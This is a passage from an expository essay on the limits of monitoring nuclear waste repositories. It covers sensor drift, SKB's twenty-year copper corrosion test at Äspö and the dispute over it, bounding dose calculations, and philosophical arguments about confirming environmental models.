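The second of these steps applies the condition about the monitoring window almost word for word. Nagra gives a parameter high priority if its value could change significantly during the monitoring period, and secondary priority if significant change is unlikely but can't be ruled out. It excludes the parameter if significant change will certainly not occur. Nagra plans to monitor for fifty years, plus at least ten more while it is still placing waste in the main repository.

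However, change alone does not make a parameter diagnostic. Suppose one quantity will rise steeply whether or not the repository is sound, and another should stay flat if it is sound. A departure from the flat line may be far better evidence than another point on the steep curve, yet the ranking puts the steep curve first. Nagra's search for criteria comes closer to identifying which readings would count against the claim. But Blechschmidt and colleagues list some high-priority parameters that have no associated criterion, so an operator could monitor those for fifty years without having defined in advance what a bad reading would be.

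The MoDeRn Project's study of the German salt concept listed thirteen ways in which the repository might depart from its expected course and assessed whether the proposed instruments would detect them. In a dry repository, they would detect six, including a weak shaft seal, previously unknown geological features and unusual movement of the salt. They would miss three, including the early failure of a waste container. Another three, including metal corrosion, were uncertain, and the question did not apply to channels cut by future glaciers. A broken container in dry salt does not change the water contents, pressures or movements that the instruments measure, so they could detect it only if brine had got in, which would mean that another barrier had also failed.

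### Sensors that drift

Drift is a slow change in a sensor's response, caused by physical and chemical effects on the sensor. It is a particular problem in a repository because the barriers also change slowly. If a pressure sensor drifts downwards by half a per cent of its range each year, it will be wrong by a fifth of its range after forty years. Nobody could tell from the readings alone whether the pressure in the clay had fallen or the sensor had drifted. Upward drift is worse because it could hide a real loss of pressure by keeping the readings steady.

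Above ground, an engineer would take out a drifting sensor and recalibrate it. In sealed clay, the usual remedy is redundancy, but several sensors of the same type in the same hot, salty clay may well drift together. The MoDeRn Project therefore also recommends measuring the same quantity by different methods. Its KBS-3 design has two types of moisture sensor with overlapping ranges. The project lists many other causes of invalid data, including broken transmission, bad placement, failed corrections for drift, and several sensors dying at once.

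Power supply is a stricter limit. The wireless units in the KBS-3 design have an expected life of ten years on a lithium battery, taking one measurement a day and transmitting once a week. Another unit that the project developed should last 20 to 25 years. Both lifetimes are shorter than a monitoring window of 50 or 100 years, and much shorter than the time before the lowest level reacts in the shaft-seal calculation, which is almost a century even with bad plugs.

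In a trial at its underground laboratory in Bure, the French waste agency ANDRA fitted instruments to a 40-metre disposal cell and ran them for 300 days. Most worked, and they recorded the rock closing the 40-millimetre gap at the sides of the steel liner in less than a month. But an optical fibre on the outside of the liner, meant to detect falling rock, produced no data, probably because vibration had damaged it during installation. The team also could not test its water-pressure sensors inside the cell, because the cell did not fill completely with water in the time available. It is easy to tell whether a fibre has failed or no rock has fallen after a few months, when the people who installed the fibre are still there, but it may be much harder in 2080.

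For this reason, later projects have worked more on the quality of components and data. Matray, Bohnert and colleagues, in *Methodology for qualifying monitoring components*, set out a multi-stage method for qualifying every part of the measuring chain, from the sensor to the cable or wireless link. MODATS, which ran from June 2021 to May 2024 with 21 organisations, dealt with how data are handled after collection. Its partners compared the practices of underground laboratories, using records from long-running experiments such as SKB's Prototype Repository at Äspö and a heater test in Belgium. Verstricht and Chen (2024), in *WP 17 MODATS*, report that the laboratories had no formal standard approach, although they shared many ideas about processing. The partners concentrated on cleaning the data and labelling each value for quality, so that people who did not collect the data can judge whether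 to rely on them.

Labels of this kind preserve what people knew about a sensor, but they cannot supply a calibration that nobody was able to make. An assessor would need to know how fast buried sensors drift to work out how much to rely on a forty-year-old reading, and Verstricht and Chen's list of achievements gives no such rate.

### Indicators for five failure modes

The table lists failure modes that matter for a KBS-3 repository, each with the best indicator an operator could realistically have. The entry for seals draws on the German calculation.

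| Failure mode | Best available indicator | Can it show anything within a century? |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer erosion | Pressure and movement of the clay around dummy canisters | Yes for piping, no for erosion by glacial meltwater |
| Sulphide corrosion | Sulphide in groundwater samples, copper from recovered dummy canisters | In part: present sulphide levels and early corrosion in a few holes |
| Earthquake shear | Small tremors and slip on known fractures | Very little, because the large earthquakes would come mostly with future ice |
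| Early manufacturing defects | Inspection of each canister before it goes underground | Yes before emplacement, almost nothing afterwards |
| Seal failure | Water pressure on both sides of the seal | Yes, within about ten years for some badly built seals |

Whether early monitoring can help predict buffer erosion depends on how the clay is lost. Piping is a risk in the first decades, so perfect swelling pressure in 2080 is good evidence against it. Chemical erosion requires very dilute water, which the MoDeRn Project considers possible at the depth of the Finnish repository only if meltwater reaches that depth in the final stages of a glacial period. For chemical erosion, the same pressure reading has a likelihood ratio near one, because clay that meltwater will later wash away initially swells just as well.

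Sulphide concentrations have a similar weakness. They are easy to sample, and high values in many boreholes would suggest a serious corrosion risk to the copper. Low values are evidence that the sulphide supply isn't already too high, but whether it stays low depends on the later chemistry of the site. Copper from a dummy canister shows how much corrosion occurred in that hole over the first decades, and the hole is unlikely to be among the most exposed.

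The safety requirement for shear is that a slip of more than five centimetres across a canister should be improbable. Instruments can detect tremors far too small to cause such a slip. Recording these tremors helps engineers understand how the rock reacts to excavation, but it has a low rating for repository performance in the Finnish list. Before a canister goes in, the operator can check which fractures cross its hole. This check on the starting conditions is probably more relevant to the risk of shear than anything a seismometer will record in the following century.

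Nearly all the evidence of a manufacturing defect is available at the beginning. A bad weld is already present when the canister leaves the factory, and an inspector who misses it is unlikely to get another chance, because the clay around the buried canister would probably hide even a leak.

All these answers depend on somebody having thought of the failure mode. A likelihood ratio requires a stated alternative hypothesis, and a process missing from the catalogue will have no row in the table and no sensor installed to detect it. The intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2014) points out that nobody can yet verify that a list of monitoring parameters is complete, except in rare cases such as the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in the United States. Varied measurements offer some protection, because an unforeseen process may change a temperature or water pressure that the operator was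 recording for another reason.

### Monitoring as reassurance

People near a repository may want readings regardless of their diagnostic value. CORDIS describes monitoring as a way to respond to public concerns. ANDRA's example programme includes gamma-radiation detectors in boreholes beside the disposal cells because the agency thinks stakeholders will expect them.

There is a good case for monitoring. When a detector finds nothing, the neighbours can learn that they are not being exposed now, which they have every right to know. In the invented example, fifty years without a detection also cut the probability of an early leak by a factor of ten, and a 2% chance of a leak within decades would matter a great deal to people who expect to live there. As long as the repository is open or easy to reopen, people can also act on a bad reading. Nagra's monitoring phase, for instance, keeps it possible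 to retrieve the waste.

People may wrongly extend this reassurance from the present to the distant future, which the readings do not cover. Suppose that residents treat each year of normal readings as slight evidence against late failure, with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 instead of 1. After fifty years, the combined ratio is 1.05^50, or about 11.5. Their probability of late failure falls from 8 per cent to less than 1 per cent, although none of the readings bear on it. Experts may make the same mistake less visibly. Modern2020's stated purpose was to build further confidence in the safety case, and a programme with that purpose can easily count a normal reading as a success when no other reading was possible.

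The MoDeRn Project held workshops with representatives of communities that host nuclear facilities in Belgium, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and also consulted regulators and advisory bodies. It reported that many stakeholders thought monitoring should test whether a repository behaves as expected, rather than set out to confirm that it does. The project concluded that they would probably trust a programme more if its designers had tried to challenge their own expectations. It also concluded that monitoring could help build public confidence, though not by itself, and that operators should be open about its limits.

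False alarms are a danger too. With hundreds of sensors in hot, wet clay, some will fail, and a sensor fault can be mistaken for a failing barrier. An operator who has promised that the readings prove safety will have trouble explaining why a bad reading does not prove the site unsafe. The MoDeRn partners recommend deciding before monitoring begins how to analyse results that differ from predictions, including how to rule out an equipment fault.

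The main problem with uninformative readings is therefore how people present them. The detectors cost little compared with the repository, and removing them would leave residents less protected. An operator could publish, for each instrument, the failure modes it could reveal and the reading that would count against safety. For the gamma detectors beside a French disposal cell, the entry would list an early leak but no failure expected thousands of years from now.

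## When the monitored conditions differ from the later ones

A sensor can accurately measure the right quantity under conditions that are about to end. Copper in a newly filled repository corrodes first in trapped air and later in groundwater that contains sulphide and no oxygen. An experiment that mostly covers the first stage gives a corrosion rate for that stage, even if it runs for twenty years. SKB has run such an experiment at the Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory, its underground research site near Oskarshamn, and the results became part of a dispute over how long copper canisters will last.

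### Twenty years at Äspö

SKB designed the Long Term Test of Buffer Material, or LOT, mainly to study clay. Between 1996 and 1999 it installed seven test parcels in boreholes about 450 metres underground. Each parcel had a copper pipe, 4.7 metres long and 11 centimetres wide, inside a stack of 38 bentonite rings. An electric heater in the lower part of the pipe simulated the warm fuel. SKB kept three "standard" parcels at no more than 90 degrees Celsius, which is fairly representative of a repository. It heated the other four, the "adverse" parcels, to maximums of 120 to 150 degrees to speed up the chemical reactions.

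Each parcel also contained four coupons, small copper plates that technicians had weighed before embedding them in the clay. After recovery, they could dissolve the corrosion products, weigh the plates again and convert the lost mass into an average depth of corrosion. The pipe was too large for this, so analysts measured how much copper had moved from it into the surrounding clay and calculated the thickness of the layer that copper had come from.

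In autumn 2019, SKB recovered the standard parcel S2 and the adverse parcel A3 after twenty years in the rock. It had already taken out three parcels after less than two years and one after six, and in 2021 it planned to end the last test in 2023. *Corrosion of copper after 20 years exposure in the bentonite field tests* (Johansson, Svensson and colleagues, 2020), a report for SKB, compares the coupons from the different parcels. The last two columns of the table are calculated by dividing the greatest loss by the length of the test, then dividing the thickness of a real canister's copper shell (50 millimetres) by that rate. A micrometre (µm) is a thousandth of a millimetre.

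| Parcels | Time in the rock | Copper lost from coupons | Highest average rate | Time to get through 50 mm at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 and A0 | 1.4 and 1.9 years | 3.7–4.8 µm | 2.5–3.4 µm a year | 15,000–20,000 years |
| A2 | 6.1 years | 1.5–2.5 µm | 0.4 µm a year | 120,000 years |
| S2 and A3 | 20 years | 0.6–1.3 µm | 0.065 µm a year | 770,000 years |

The coupons that spent twenty years underground lost less copper than those that spent less than two. Copper loss is irreversible, so conditions in the parcels must have differed from early on, probably in how much oxygen reached the coupons and how the clay took up water. The resulting difference in early copper loss was larger than the loss added in later years.

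The heated pipes corroded more than the coupons. On the hottest parts, the greatest depth of corrosion was 9.6 µm in A2 after six years, and 4.8 µm in S2 and 13.8 µm in A3 after twenty years. The cold upper parts of S2 and A3 lost only 0.2 to 0.6 µm.

### How the average rate depends on the length of the test

Someone who extrapolated from the shortest tests would conclude that the canisters fail long before 100,000 years. The twenty-year coupons would give the same person a comfortable margin, although the copper and the clay are the same. Suppose that the metal loses a depth d in a brief early phase and then corrodes at a steady rate r. After T years, the average is

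average rate = (d + r × T) / T = d / T + r

While d/T is much larger than r, the average rate mostly reflects the length of the test. Doubling the time then nearly halves the average rate, even though little more copper has corroded. On the hottest parts of the pipes, the average fell from 1.6 µm a year in A2 to 0.7 µm a year in A3. Johansson and colleagues expected this decline and warn that none of these averages represents long-term corrosion.

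The average still gives an approximate upper limit on the later rate, because the total loss includes any corrosion after the early phase. To get through 50 millimetres in 100,000 years, corrosion would have to average 0.5 µm a year, which would have taken 10 µm off a coupon in twenty years. The coupons lost about 1 µm. This rules out such a rate for their own conditions, which were sound clay, temperatures between about 25 and 55 degrees, and groundwater with very little sulphide.

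The hottest part of the A3 pipe gives no such upper limit, because it lost 13.8 µm in twenty years, which is more than 0.5 µm a year. If trapped oxygen caused that loss, the process is over and the average rate can't be used to predict future losses. If another reaction caused it and continues at the same pace, a canister shell would last about 72,000 years. Most of the dispute over LOT is about which of these happened.

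### From trapped oxygen to sulphide

When builders close a deposition hole, air remains in the pores of the clay and in the gaps around it. The oxygen attacks the copper and forms cuprite, a copper oxide:

4 Cu + O₂ → 2 Cu₂O

Some of the copper loses a second electron and becomes copper(II), which sticks to the clay. Copper(II) can later attack fresh metal, so corrosion caused by oxygen may continue for a while after the oxygen is gone. This does not raise the maximum total corrosion, because each molecule of oxygen can corrode at most four atoms of copper, whether directly or through copper(II).

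The trapped air therefore limits how much copper its oxygen can corrode. Johansson and colleagues estimate that a LOT parcel began with about 70 litres of air, containing 0.65 moles of oxygen. That is enough to corrode 2.6 moles of copper, or about 18 cubic centimetres, which is equivalent to a layer about 13 µm thick over the pipe's 1.38 square metres of surface. The average loss across the pipe was around 1.5 µm in S2 and 5 µm in A3, well within the limit. The hot parts probably lost far more than the cold ones because air could travel along the open gap beside the pipe to where it reacted fastest.

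The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) also reviewed the LOT results in *Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens granskning av SKB:s analys och rapportering av kopparkorrosionsresultat* (2021), which cites an estimate that trapped oxygen would corrode a total of half a millimetre of the copper shell in a real repository. This is 1 per cent of the shell's thickness, so trapped oxygen alone will not breach a canister.

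Nobody measured how long the oxygen lasted in LOT. In some comparable experiments it disappeared within months, but in a large Swiss test called FEBEX the gas still contained a few per cent oxygen after a few years. Johansson and colleagues think the oxygen in LOT probably ran out in less than a year.

After that, the main threat is sulphide, which arrives dissolved in groundwater or comes from bacteria that make it out of sulphate:

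2 Cu + HS⁻ + H⁺ → Cu₂S + H₂

The supply of oxygen is fixed and runs out, but sulphide keeps arriving for as long as groundwater does. Once the oxygen is gone, the corrosion rate depends almost entirely on how fast sulphide reaches the copper. Removing 50 millimetres of copper from one square metre takes about 3,500 moles of sulphide. At 10⁻⁵ moles per litre, the top of the range that Strömberg and colleagues give for the groundwater, that is all the sulphide in some 350,000 cubic metres of water. Sulphide can pass through sound clay only by diffusion, which is very slow. If the clay has washed away, flowing water can carry sulphide directly to the metal. The long-term rate therefore varies from hole to hole, and a test measures it only in a hole that has the right water and has been left long enough.

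LOT had reached the beginning of this phase. On the twenty-year coupons, the analysts found patches of copper and sulphur, including a layer about a quarter of a micrometre thick and particles smaller than a tenth. But even these traces are hard to turn into a rate, because sulphide also reacts with cuprite that is already there:

Cu₂O + HS⁻ → Cu₂S + OH⁻

This changes the old corrosion product without consuming more metal. Finding copper sulphide therefore shows that sulphide has arrived, but is little guide to how fast it will thin a canister. Two outside experts who checked the report for SKB disagreed about the finding. One thought the microscopy was good enough to identify copper sulphide. The other had some doubts, and thought the parcels might still count as oxidising after twenty years because so much copper(II) remained in the clay.

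### The dispute over what corroded the copper

SSM found the results reliable and in line with what established chemistry predicts for the time just after closure. According to Strömberg and colleagues, SSM reasoned that most of the corrosion must have happened early, because its extent after twenty years is similar to that in the tests SKB stopped after a few years. The corrosion products also fit an attack by oxygen at the start. Strömberg and colleagues add that part of the experiment gives reasonably convincing evidence that sulphide corrosion has begun, which none of the shorter tests did, while other parts may still be fairly oxidising.

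The researchers who think that copper corrodes in oxygen-free water read the same results differently. Two of them, Peter Szakálos and Christofer Leygraf of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, attribute the corrosion to a reaction with water itself:

Cu + H₂O → CuOH + ½ H₂

This corrosion is anoxic, meaning it needs no oxygen. It also needs no sulphide, so a limited stock of air or a slow supply of sulphide would not protect the canister. MKG, which reviews nuclear waste plans for Swedish environmental groups, wrote to SSM that the two researchers regard the LOT results as evidence of such corrosion in Swedish groundwater, and as catastrophic for the KBS-3 method.

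According to SSM's summary, MKG believes that microbes and minerals in the clay consumed the oxygen before much of it could reach the copper. It cites a full-scale test at Mont Terri in Switzerland, where a tunnel became free of oxygen within months, and an earlier SKB experiment in which bacteria used up the oxygen in groundwater within days. MKG also argues that cuprite does not prove that oxygen caused the corrosion, since a reaction with water would produce it too. It asks why the hottest copper in A3 lost 13.8 µm in twenty years when A2 lost 9.6 µm in six, if both parcels had the same amount of oxygen.

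MKG makes a good point that finding cuprite does little to distinguish the two explanations if both predict it. Copper(II) is better evidence, because the anoxic reactions as usually written yield only copper(I), while oxygen readily produces copper(II). Analysts found a copper(II) compound under the bottom plates of both twenty-year parcels, and the copper in the clay had the steep distribution that copper(II) tends to leave.

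The coupons are even better evidence. They lost about 1 µm of copper in twenty years, whereas they would have lost between 40 and 70 µm if they had kept corroding in water at the rate of the one-year tests. A reaction with water that nearly stops after the first year could explain the small loss, but it would also do little harm to a canister.

The difference between A2 and A3 is harder to settle. Johansson and colleagues note that the clay beside the hottest part of A3 took four to six years to reach its final pressure, while the same part of A2 was saturated in less than two. The air gap beside the pipe may therefore have stayed open longer in A3. This is plausible, but nobody recorded when either gap closed. If MKG is right and the whole 4.2 µm difference came from corrosion during the extra fourteen years, the copper corroded at 0.3 µm a year, at temperatures above those expected in a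 repository. At that rate, corrosion would get through a canister shell in about 170,000 years. The comparison isn't strong evidence for that rate, because the coupons in the same two parcels differ in the opposite direction.

Strömberg and colleagues also answer the chemical claim. A reaction that releases hydrogen stops once enough hydrogen has built up around the metal. The reaction that forms cuprite stops at a hydrogen pressure of about a billionth of a bar, when almost no copper has corroded. Researchers who defend anoxic corrosion have proposed a thousandth of a bar for the reaction that forms CuOH, but several later attempts to isolate that compound have failed. Even if it exists, the reaction could continue only as fast as hydrogen escaped through the clay and rock, which would be extremely slow. The groundwater probably contains a little hydrogen already, which would slow the reaction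 further, although measurements from the site are sparse.

LOT is still not a good test of the anoxic hypothesis. Galson Sciences, the consultancy that SSM hired for an external review, concluded that nobody can establish with certainty that the copper corroded mainly while oxygen was present, but it found no evidence in the experiment that SKB's interpretation was wrong. Johansson and colleagues say that LOT can't show whether copper corrodes in pure oxygen-free water, because the trapped air could account for about as much corrosion as they measured and groundwater is not pure water. They rely on laboratory experiments for that question.

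Much of the uncertainty comes from what nobody recorded at the start. SKB did not track the chemical conditions beside the copper, and according to Galson the technology for doing so was limited in the 1990s. Titanium tubes that later supplied water stood open to the tunnel for four months, which let in an unknown amount of extra oxygen. Nobody had mapped the copper surfaces before installation, so the analysts could not tell which pits were new. They found a pit 57 µm deep on a coupon from S2, but unused coupons kept in a dry room for the same twenty years had pits up to about 30 µm deep. MKG asked for new, simpler LOT tests that would measure how the oxygen disappears. This seems sensible, since such tests would separate the two explanations far better than another twenty years without oxygen readings.

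### Clay that stays dry for longer than anyone watches

LOT also went through its early phase faster than many real deposition holes will. The test site was rather dry, so SKB drilled into a nearby water-bearing fracture and piped the water to the parcels. Even so, the clay in S2, which was only 9 centimetres thick, took about four years to become saturated.

The buffer around a real canister will be 35 centimetres thick. Water soaks into clay roughly as heat spreads through a wall, so the time needed grows with about the square of the thickness. The real buffer is nearly four times as thick as the one in LOT and would need about fifteen times as long:

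4 years × (35 / 9)² ≈ 60 years

That is a rough figure for a hole with as good a water supply as LOT had. It equals the time from groundbreaking to sealing at Forsmark, where most holes will be drier. Strömberg and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of the Forsmark holes are expected to have no connection to the fracture network, so water can reach the clay only through nearly solid rock. They expect a significant share of the holes to take a long time to resaturate. SKB's estimates for Forsmark range from tens to thousands of years, depending on the hole.

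A dry hole protects its copper canister, because little water means little sulphide, but it also makes the long-term safety claim harder to check. The claim depends on the clay buffer taking up water and swelling, which takes longer in dry rock. Many of the buffers may still be taking up water when SKB seals the repository. Monitoring up to that point cannot confirm that the unswollen clay will form a tight seal. It also cannot measure how the copper corrodes under later conditions, when the slow diffusion of dissolved sulphide should control the corrosion for most of the claimed period.

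Copper in an unsaturated hole may also corrode in a way that later stops. Bacteria in the tunnel backfill can produce sulphide, which can move as a gas through the clay's air-filled pores while the clay is dry. Dissolved sulphide diffuses about 100,000 times more slowly. The gas would mainly reach the top of the canister, until the swelling clay closed the pores. Strömberg and colleagues treat the combined loss from trapped oxygen and gaseous sulphide as millimetres, which is small compared with the canister's 50 mm of copper but too large to leave out.

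Suppose an operator digs up two dummy canisters after fifty years, one from a dry hole and one from a wet hole. The copper from the dry hole will show the effects of air and perhaps of gaseous sulphide, while the canister from the wet hole may have spent a decade or two in saturated clay. Averaging the two copper losses would give a rate that applies to neither state. The operator could reach the saturated state sooner by wetting the clay artificially, as SKB did in LOT, but would then learn little about the dry period that many real canisters will go through. It would probably be best to run tests with and without artificial wetting and report them separately, with the dates when each hole ran out of oxygen and its clay became saturated.

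### Calculations that assume the worst about one barrier

Analysts can partly avoid having to predict conditions that were not monitored by using a bounding calculation. They assume that something has gone as badly wrong as it could, or nearly so, and work out the consequences. If these are tolerable, they don't need to know exactly how likely the assumption is. SSM did this in the corrosion dispute, alongside its review of the chemistry. It assumed for the sake of argument that the canisters would perform badly and estimated how much radiation people would then receive.

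In the most extreme case, every canister has failed on the day of closure, and the peak dose is close to natural background, though far above the Swedish limit. This result does not depend on the copper lasting, so it holds whether oxygen, sulphide or water destroys the canisters, but it does assume that the clay and rock still slow the escape of radioactive substances. A calculation done for SSM closely matched SKB's own, which is a useful check on the arithmetic. Agreement would not reveal an error in data that both had used, and Strömberg and colleagues say that such repeat calculations need a separate review of the inputs.

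SSM also considered failures spread evenly over periods of different lengths. Longer periods gave lower peak doses, because fewer canisters release their contents at the same time. Assuming that every canister fails suddenly at closure is therefore pessimistic, even for someone who expects the copper to perform poorly.

In the other bounding case, the copper remains but most of the clay is gone. Only a handful of canisters fail within a million years in this calculation, because few lose the 0.05 µm of copper a year that failure would require. SSM assumed that groundwater flowed directly past every canister and always contained 10⁻⁵ moles of sulphide per litre everywhere. The timing is also pessimistic, since Strömberg and colleagues expect that water will not flow freely past a canister in any hole until a large part of the first 100,000 years has passed.

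In this case, the rock and the thickness of the copper protect the canisters. The calculation uses the water flows that analysts have assigned to the deposition holes, many of which receive hardly any water. If analysts underestimated the flows to the most exposed holes, more canisters would fail than calculated. The calculation also uses the highest sulphide concentration measured in today's groundwater, so it does not cover a future in which the chemistry of the site changes and the water carries more sulphide.

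The eroded-clay case also assumes that copper thins evenly. Experience suggests that the deepest pits may be 4 to 25 times as deep as the average loss. Strömberg and colleagues think even a factor of 25 would make little difference where the clay is intact. Where the clay erodes, they think it matters little for the regulatory limit, because erosion affects few holes and comes late. This kind of calculation does not work for stress corrosion cracking, in which tension and sulphide together open a crack. Analysts can calculate how much sulphide would dissolve 50 millimetres of copper, but nobody knows how much would start a dangerous crack. Experiments have produced nothing resembling such a crack at sulphide concentrations below 10⁻³ moles per litre, a hundred times the value in SSM's case.

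Each calculation removes one barrier but relies on others, which must also last through conditions nobody has monitored. The calculation that assumes every canister has failed relies on the clay staying in place, and the one that assumes the clay has eroded relies on the copper corroding slowly. Glacial meltwater could undermine both assumptions in the same hole, as in SKB's corrosion failure mode, and in that case the safety claim again depends on a model of the rock under ice.

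## What agreement or conflict with a model shows

Nobody can compare a model of the rock under ice at Forsmark with the real thing until the next ice sheet arrives. Until then, an operator can only compare the model's predictions for the next few decades with measurements. That comparison alone cannot establish that the model is right or wrong, though people may reject the model if these early predictions fail, or trust what it predicts for the year 50,000 if they come true.

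### Why a match cannot prove a model

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that observations can confirm a model of a natural system only in part. They were objecting to claims, common in studies of proposed waste sites, that somebody had "verified" or "validated" a model. The US Department of Energy (DOE), for example, defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". The argument has five premises:

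1. Nobody can prove a statement about a system true unless the system is closed, meaning that the statement covers everything that could affect the result.
2. Models of natural systems are never closed.
3. Different models can fit the same data.
4. A correct prediction does not prove the premises that produced it.
5. A model that matches the past may still fail in the future.

Oreskes and colleagues explain closure with the sentence "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds nobody at home, because the speaker's mother has died. The speaker meant what they said, but the sentence left out something that mattered. Some of the mathematics inside a computer model is closed, and a programmer may be able to prove it correct. A groundwater model as a whole also needs inputs, such as how easily each block of rock conducts water. The model's blocks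 may be metres or kilometres across, but hydrologists usually measure conductivity on a much smaller scale. They don't know exactly how the small-scale values combine, and drilling enough holes to measure every block might change how the rock conducts water.

The third premise matters most when the claimed period is long. Suppose that in one model copper thins steadily by 0.05 micrometres a year, or 1.00 micrometre in twenty years. A second model adds a loss of 0.00005 micrometres times the square of the number of years, which brings the twenty-year total to 1.02 micrometres. The coupons in SKB's twenty-year test at Äspö differed from each other by far more than 0.02 micrometres, so such a test could not distinguish the models. The first model predicts a loss of 5 millimetres over 100,000 years, while the second predicts that a 50-millimetre shell would be gone after about 31,000 years. Chemists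 may have good reasons to reject the second model, but those reasons have to come from what they know about corrosion rather than from the test.

Two mistakes can also cancel out, so that a faulty model gives the right answer and nobody notices.

The fourth premise concerns the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a speaker says they will stay home and revise a paper when it rains, a visitor who finds them doing so can't conclude that it is raining. They may be working in good weather because the paper is urgent. It is the same mistake to infer from fifty years without a leak that a repository is safe.

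Oreskes and colleagues support the last premise with evidence as well as logic. Hydrologists have taken groundwater models that once matched past records and compared their predictions with what happened later. A review of five such studies found that none of the models had made accurate predictions. Usually, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or something had changed unexpectedly. In several cases, they had fitted the model to a record too short to include the range of natural conditions. Five cases are not many, but a model checked against monitoring from only one regime could fail in the same way.

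Oreskes and colleagues accept that much of this argument applies to every scientific hypothesis, and they suspect that it also applies to many economic and artificial intelligence models, so it cannot show that repository models are worse than others. They also accept that matches make a model more probable, especially if they are numerous and varied. This is compatible with using likelihood ratios, which never give certainty either. The argument does rule out treating "validated" as a guarantee that a model is correct. Oreskes and colleagues say they have never seen anyone write in a paper that the data invalidated their model, which suggests that many validation exercises had only one possible outcome.

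### From tests of a few years to 10,000

One of the three, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, had already made a more specific objection in *Risk Estimation and Expert Judgment* (1992). She examined the studies of Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock in Nevada where the DOE was considering a repository, and argued that tests lasting a few years or less cannot support precise predictions for 10,000 years.

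The tests were short. Researchers had described investigations of 304 days and of nine years as "long-term", and experiments of 6, 11 or 18 months were more typical. Even a 3.5-year test on spent fuel covers only about one part in 2,900 of a 10,000-year period. The rainfall record, which matters because water could carry waste away, covered about thirty years. Yet the regulations required great precision. The waste packages had to contain the waste almost completely for 300 to 1,000 years, and the release rate after that could not exceed one part in 100,000 a year.

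A panel of 14 DOE-appointed reviewers supported part of Shrader-Frechette's case, writing that projected rates of volcanic and tectonic activity have large uncertainties that standard statistical methods cannot quantify. She went further and concluded that the problem seems to count against permanent geological disposal of high-level waste anywhere, at least for now.

Her objection is strong when the only reason to expect something to continue is that it has continued until now. For instance, the DOE had concluded that Yucca Mountain would meet the standards if present conditions persisted for 10,000 years, which leaves open whether they will. The objection is weaker when there is a physical limit, such as the fixed amount of oxygen that builders trap around a copper canister. A short test can then support a long prediction, because it only has to show that the limited process is the one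 at work.

She also overstates one of the risks when she says that an event with a probability of one in a million a year, such as dangerous volcanic activity, would be virtually certain during the repository's lifetime. Over the 10,000 years covered by the regulations she discusses, the probability is about 1 per cent. Some of the waste remains radioactive for a million years, but even over that period the probability is only about 63 per cent.

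### Testing whether a model is good enough

Wendy Parker, a philosopher at Durham University, argued at a conference on climate and Earth system models that evaluators should test hypotheses about a model instead of trying to confirm or refute the model itself (Parker 2017, *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models*). One such hypothesis is that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

This avoids much of the 1994 argument, because a model does not have to be true in every detail to be useful. In SKB's central corrosion case, the dose is so far below the Swedish limit that a model could underestimate it by a factor of ten and still be right about whether the repository meets the limit. The same model might be useless for predicting which canister will fail first. Parker argues that thinking about purposes changes practice, including what people choose to measure when judging a model.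 She also thinks it helps prevent what she calls "confidence creep". For example, people might trust a model for a use they have tested and gradually come to trust it for others.

Oreskes and colleagues considered an earlier version of this idea. A team working on waste repositories had asked only that a model be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this standard assumes the regulations themselves are adequate. The team had also argued that testing a model under conditions irrelevant to compliance wastes money and may lead people to reject a model that is good enough. Oreskes and colleagues disagreed, because success under varied conditions supports the model's basic picture and failure shows where it stops working.

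The first reply does not apply to Parker's proposal, since a purpose need not be compliance with a regulation. The proposal also makes clear what the evidence has to support. But SKB's purpose is to calculate doses in later regimes, so much of that evidence still has to come from outside the monitoring period.

### Fitted matches and risky predictions

Another reply is that some matches between a model and data support the model more than others. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning it would probably have failed if the theory were false. A model's fit to data does not meet this condition if someone adjusted the model until it fit.

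Adjustment of this kind, called calibration, is normal in groundwater modelling. Hydrologists usually know the water levels in their wells better than the properties of the rock between them, so they vary the rock properties until the calculated levels match the measured ones. Some then test the model on data they had set aside. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually fails this test at first, and the modellers adjust it again. The reserved data then become part of the calibration, so the final match no longer tests the model.

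Suppose, for example, that a model is as likely to be right as wrong. After calibration, it has a 0.95 probability of matching the water levels if it is right and 0.90 if it is wrong, because it has enough adjustable values to fit almost anything. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so a match raises the probability that the model is right from 50 to 51 per cent. Before miners dig a tunnel nearby, the modeller publishes a narrow range for how far the digging will lower the water pressure in a new borehole. If this prediction has a 0.80 probability of success with a right model and 0.05 with a wrong one, the likelihood ratio is 16, and a success raises the probability that the model is right from 50 to 94 per cent.

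Oreskes and colleagues are right that neither match proves the model, but the second match is far better evidence. Operators can make such predictions about a repository before they place instruments in it. However, a prediction supports the long-term claim only if it depends on the part of the model that matters later.

### Whether conflict is more decisive

According to Oreskes and colleagues, a model can reproduce the data and still be wrong, although a failure to reproduce them shows that it is faulty in some way. They add that a prediction depends on the model and on many auxiliary assumptions about the site, the samples and the instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but it is often impossible to tell which.

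When observations conflict with a model, scientists can keep the theory and change an assumption, as several philosophers, including W. V. O. Quine and Thomas Kuhn, have pointed out. Oreskes and colleagues reply that scientists can still, in principle, prove a theory false, but can never prove one true. In practice, scientists can be no more certain of a refutation than of the auxiliary assumptions behind it.

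Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident in a model implying that no recent water has reached a certain depth. If the model is wrong, a search will report recent water with probability 0.9. If the model is right, the search may still report some if samples are contaminated. The table shows how confident the assessor should be after each result.

| Chance that contamination produces a false report | Confidence if the search reports recent water | Confidence if it reports none |
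|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 30% | 75% | 98% |

If the samples are clean, a result that conflicts with the model nearly rules it out, while one that agrees raises the model's probability by only nine percentage points. If there is a serious risk of contamination, the model is still the more probable explanation after the same conflicting result.

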